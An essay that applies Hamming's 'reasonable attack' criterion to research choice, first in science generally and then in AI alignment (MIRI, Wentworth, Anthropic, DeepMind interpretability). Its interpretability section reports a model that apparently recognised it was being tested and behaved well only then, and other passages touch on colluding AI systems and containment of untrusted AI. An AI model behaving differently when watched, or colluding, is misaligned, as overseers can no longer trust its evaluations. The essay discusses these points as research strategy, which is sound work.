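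The objection works against the version of the question that asks for the single most important problem, but it is weaker against the criterion, which only determines which problems count as important. The great scientists Hamming described kept 10 to 20 problems in mind, so they could leave the most important one to other people and still work on an important problem. The criterion can also account for part of the objection if "you have a reasonable attack" refers to the individual researcher. Once many people have tried the obvious approaches, a newcomer without a fresh idea may have no reasonable attack.

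Hamming's criterion doesn't fully account for neglectedness. Suppose a newcomer has an excellent attack, but five other groups are about to try the same one. The problem passes Hamming's test, yet the newcomer will add almost nothing, because somebody else would get the result anyway.

Neglectedness has the opposite weakness, in that it can favour a problem nobody knows how to attack. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on antigravity, for example, because they had no attack on it. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. A commenter on Kwa's post had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. A researcher who finds a neglected problem should therefore check for a reasonable attack before counting the neglect as an advantage.

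### How often scientists take risks

Hamming complained that the average scientist does safe work that he doesn't expect to matter. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) measured something close to this in biomedical chemistry. It used about 6.5 million abstracts from 1934 to 2008 to build a network in which two chemicals are linked once they have appeared in the same article. It then classified each link in a later article as a repeat of a known link, a new link between known chemicals, or a "jump" to a chemical not yet in the network.

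From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. The proportions barely changed, although the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

Riskier papers were cited more once published. Over three years, papers with only repeated links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a jump 12.90. To judge whether the risk was worthwhile, Foster and colleagues multiplied the chance of publication by the average number of citations, the same kind of product as in the worked example. A new link does at least as well as a repeat on this measure if its chance of publication is at least 76% as high (8.38 ÷ 11.00), and a jump does if its chance is at least 65% as high. The researchers thought the real chances were probably lower, and concluded that the risk is not worthwhile on average. But they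 had no record of projects that failed to produce a paper, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of the failure rate.

They also examined 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes. The winners made jumps and new links within a subfield more often than other scientists did. This fits Hamming's view that great scientists take on more than routine work, but the researchers left open whether prizewinners start more risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier.

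The study supports Hamming's complaint better than it supports his criterion. Every project in it had an attack good enough to produce a paper, so it has no data on people who worked on problems without such an attack. A new link is also a poor measure of importance. A chemist can test an unstudied pair of compounds by a routine method, while another can make progress on a major disease by studying a familiar pair.

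The researchers' advice bears on the choice between a cutoff and a product. James Evans, one of the three, said in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* that encouraging more risk would mean rewarding scientists as a group, "like Bell Labs did in its heyday", or funding individuals independently of their projects. In the worked example, a researcher who spent 40 years on problem C, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance each year, would have about a 1 in 250 chance of ever succeeding. A funder with hundreds of such unlikely projects can reasonably use the product, because a few successes could make up for all the failures. But Hamming was advising scientists, who each have only one career in which to succeed.

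## Does AI alignment have a reasonable attack, and how should that guide research?

Alignment researchers have attacks on many small problems, such as getting a model to stop lying in a particular test. The whole problem includes controlling systems much smarter than people, and they have no attack on it that most of them expect to work. They disagree about whether progress on the small problems adds up to progress on the whole problem, and about what to work on if it doesn't.

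In 2019, a commenter on *The Hamming Question* thought that alignment had no reasonable attack, but wrote that the stakes forced people to consider "what is reasonable in a relative sense". On this view, a researcher takes the best available attack, however poor it is. That drops Hamming's requirement that the attack be reasonable, because even antigravity has a least bad attack. But work on antigravity can wait until somebody has an idea, whereas AI companies keep building more capable systems whether or not anybody knows how to align them.

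In 2022, commenters on *Research Hamming Questions*, a list of prompts by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, debated how to apply the criterion to alignment. One thought that alignment was an important problem in Hamming's sense, but that any particular approach to it was too small to be one. Another treated the approaches as attacks on the problem, citing agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal reasoner would model the world and make decisions) and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). If neither was a reasonable attack, this commenter concluded, Hamming would not have thought alignment important. Someone accepted this division between problem and attacks but objected that Hamming's scheme is "not quite applicable to pre-paradigmatic fields", where researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, methods or standards of success.

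The objection has some force, because researchers without shared concepts will disagree about whether a first step is relevant to the problem. One alignment researcher who worked through Wentworth's prompts wrote "We don't know what agents are" and "We don't know what alignment means".

The person who raised the objection also suggested starting with a task that would be easy for anyone who really understood the subject. The researcher's answers contain a good example, which is ensuring that a trained robot does between 2 and 10 jumping jacks in each trial. The researcher thought this would take more effort than it should. The task is a long way from aligning a superhuman system, but someone could start it now and learn from failing. So a confused field may have a reasonable attack on its confusion before it has one on its main problem.

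### Going straight at the hard parts

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) told alignment researchers to "Tackle the Hamming Problems, Don't Avoid Them". He used the term for obstacles that researchers run into repeatedly and "have no idea how to solve", such as understanding what goes on inside a neural network. He added that a problem that seems fairly solvable is probably not one of them. This is nearly the reverse of the view held by Hamming, who excluded time travel from the important problems because physicists had no attack on it.

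Wentworth argued that people who avoid the hard parts of alignment waste years. Many of them propose to align a future AI just well enough for it to solve the hard parts for them. When a workaround like this fails, nobody is any closer to solving them, and he thought this was why alignment research mostly doesn't build on itself. In his 2021 post *The Plan*, he compared improving alignment methods step by step to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon.

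His own research fits Hamming's criterion better than his slogan does. He was studying abstraction, or how high-level concepts such as "tree" relate to lower-level details. He expected that within months he would have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, and he could say why they mattered, since they might show whether a neural network has a concept of human values. He gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time and expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years. Four years later, researchers were still arguing about whether anyone could fully understand a neural network.

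The commenter adamShimi broadly agreed with Wentworth but asked what to do if a hard part is "not merely Hard, but actually Impossible". The commenter suggested trying to prove it impossible, because in theoretical computer science such a proof often means only that the problem needs reframing. Hamming also recommended studying why a thing can't be done. Wentworth answered several of adamShimi's other points but not this one.

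Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had earlier defended working on problems that look impossible. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), he argued that a problem can look impossible merely because we don't understand it. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a problem is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between problems, because antigravity feels impossible too.

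Tor Økland Barstad, a self-described hobbyist, defended workarounds as extra protection. He wanted people to keep trying to align the first superintelligent system, but also to prepare for failure by containing the system and finding safe ways to get useful work out of it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so people might be able to use help from an AI they don't trust. They could also align several systems by different imperfect methods and compare their answers. Agreement would mean little if the methods shared a flaw or the systems colluded, but Barstad's argument holds as long as a second layer catches some failures of the first.

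People who accept Wentworth's advice can disagree about which problems it covers. Koen Holtman endorsed the principle and named two neglected Hamming problems: influencing policy and writing actual human values into software by hand. Another commenter doubted that the second would do much good.

### Choosing what can be worked on now

MIRI's early research agenda favored problems that researchers could already work on. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They took four of their six topics from the first challenge, which they said raised the most tractable questions. By tractable questions they meant ones that are "concrete and admit immediate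 progress". This is much closer to Hamming's idea of an attack than to the effective altruists' definition of tractability, the ratio of progress to resources.

Soares and Fallenstein supported this choice with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches a branching tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now had the concepts they needed to design practical methods. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to develop similar concepts for intelligence in general.

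Researchers can make immediate progress on a question and still be asking the wrong one. In *The Plan*, Wentworth criticised MIRI's work on agents that build copies of themselves, which framed the problem in terms of formal systems that prove things about their successors. He would have treated the problem as a simple model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI judged that the field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what alignment requires.

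In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and his co-author rated safety problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They considered only problems open to machine learning experiments, so they applied a cutoff before rating anything. All four of their alignment problems got three dots for importance and neglectedness, so they differed only in tractability. Making models honest got two dots for tractability, and automating moral philosophy, which nobody was working on, got one. The neglectedness and tractability ratings also overlap. Almost nobody had tried to make AI systems averse to power, which raised that problem's rating for neglectedness and also for tractability, since it was one reason to expect easy progress.

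In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), Anthropic's alignment team called it a central challenge to find "concrete technical work that can be done today" against the dangers of future systems. One of the team's suggestions is to train simple detectors on a model's internal activity to recognise when it is writing insecure code. Researchers can start on this now, but they may have to train the detectors on artificial examples, which the team warned might not resemble what a dangerous model would produce.

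Critics object that choosing problems this way leads researchers to study whatever is easy. MIRI described most work in the field as "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or as assuming them away. The objection is serious because alignment has no experiment like dropping an antihydrogen atom, which settles a question regardless of what anyone expected. But the objection applies to theory as well as experiment, since MIRI chose its own theoretical questions partly for their tractability. A researcher can reduce the risk by saying in advance which result would show that the easy problem is unrelated to the hard one.

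### Leaving technical research

MIRI eventually decided that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) says it began cutting its alignment research late that year. It then made policy and public communication its main priorities, and now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the halt should last long enough for the world "to find some realistic path forward".

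MIRI continued some technical work. It wrote that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. This matches the 2019 commenter's relative standard. Politicians and the public had taken MIRI's warnings more seriously in 2023 than it expected, which was some evidence that it could make a start. Yudkowsky and Soares also proposed first enhancing human intelligence and then leaving alignment to the smarter people who result.

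Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the medium to long term, and wanted technical work that would support regulation, for example on safety standards.

A commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI had given up too early. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, until Einstein dropped the assumption behind it. A field can therefore look stuck when its only problem is the wrong concepts, and then progress very quickly once those are replaced.

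The small number of attempts is a strong argument against calling alignment hopeless, but a weaker one against MIRI's claim, which is about whether there is enough time to solve it. Einstein's success shows that a breakthrough can come suddenly, but nobody needed relativity by a deadline, and the example leaves out the fields that stayed stuck. If nobody can predict when a reasonable attack will appear, there is a good case for paying more people to look for one and for trying to gain time.

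### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside neural networks, have had a more concrete version of this argument. Their most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional view was that nobody could work out what such models are thinking. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this goal but still wanted some people to pursue it.

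The team now picks a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. In exploratory work, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a proxy task. If they can't find one, they usually move on.

The team had learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler components. It spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful that reduction was. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

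The DeepMind team's main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could detect that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledged that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but doubted that it had.

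The team's position is close to Hamming's. Some future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and the team calls detecting deception in them "an extremely important problem". But it doesn't know what such models will look like, so it finds the problem hard to study productively, and in such cases it usually advises waiting.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding still deserves a large research effort, because a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on a new kind of model. He also argued that researchers can measure their progress by removing every part of a network that their explanation leaves out and checking whether the network still performs the task. A well-known explanation of one simple behaviour from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention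 heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

This comparison makes the newer method look better than it should, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 work explained an existing one. Gao accepted that the method can't scale to the largest models. He also wrote that full understanding "might not even be possible" but that its benefits are hard to beat. A commenter disliked that argument for the same reason Hamming dismissed antigravity, which is that a large benefit doesn't justify pursuing something probably impossible. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue.

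The DeepMind team also drew the opposite criticism. A commenter whom others called Richard argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more limited work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, argues that a field that tries to pursue both understanding and better scores will end up pursuing the scores.

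The best evidence for Richard's side comes from the DeepMind post itself. One project it describes began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the network that seemed to correspond to that character, which gave them something definite to test. According to the post, the project might have gone nowhere if they had started with proxy tasks. A strict two-week limit could also have ended it.

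By Hamming's criterion, both sides have a reasonable attack on a specific problem. Gao can name his next target, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 (OpenAI's small language model from 2018), and Nanda's team can name its next test. Neither can yet show that the results will carry over to much more capable systems. Given that uncertainty, it seems sensible for the field to fund both approaches, and for each researcher to choose the one where they have the better idea.

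### Can anyone tell which attacks are promising?

All these policies depend on people being able to judge an attack before trying it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability in *TASTE*, using 92 expert-labeled pairs of AI safety proposals. The best AI model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for guessing.

The human figure measures agreement with the experts' labels, not accuracy in predicting which proposals succeed. It is some evidence that people share a sense of what makes a proposal good, but experts in a pre-paradigmatic field could agree with one another and all be wrong, as physicists were about the ether.

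AI systems can make progress without good judgement about which ideas are promising if they can try an idea and see a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported that their AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small models. An agent working on such a failure can test many ideas and keep whichever lowers the failure rate.

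This is a strong attack on failures that people already know how to measure, but it doesn't yet extend to those the measurement misses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of 0% before anyone altered its internal activity, so an agent working to lower that rate would have found nothing to fix.
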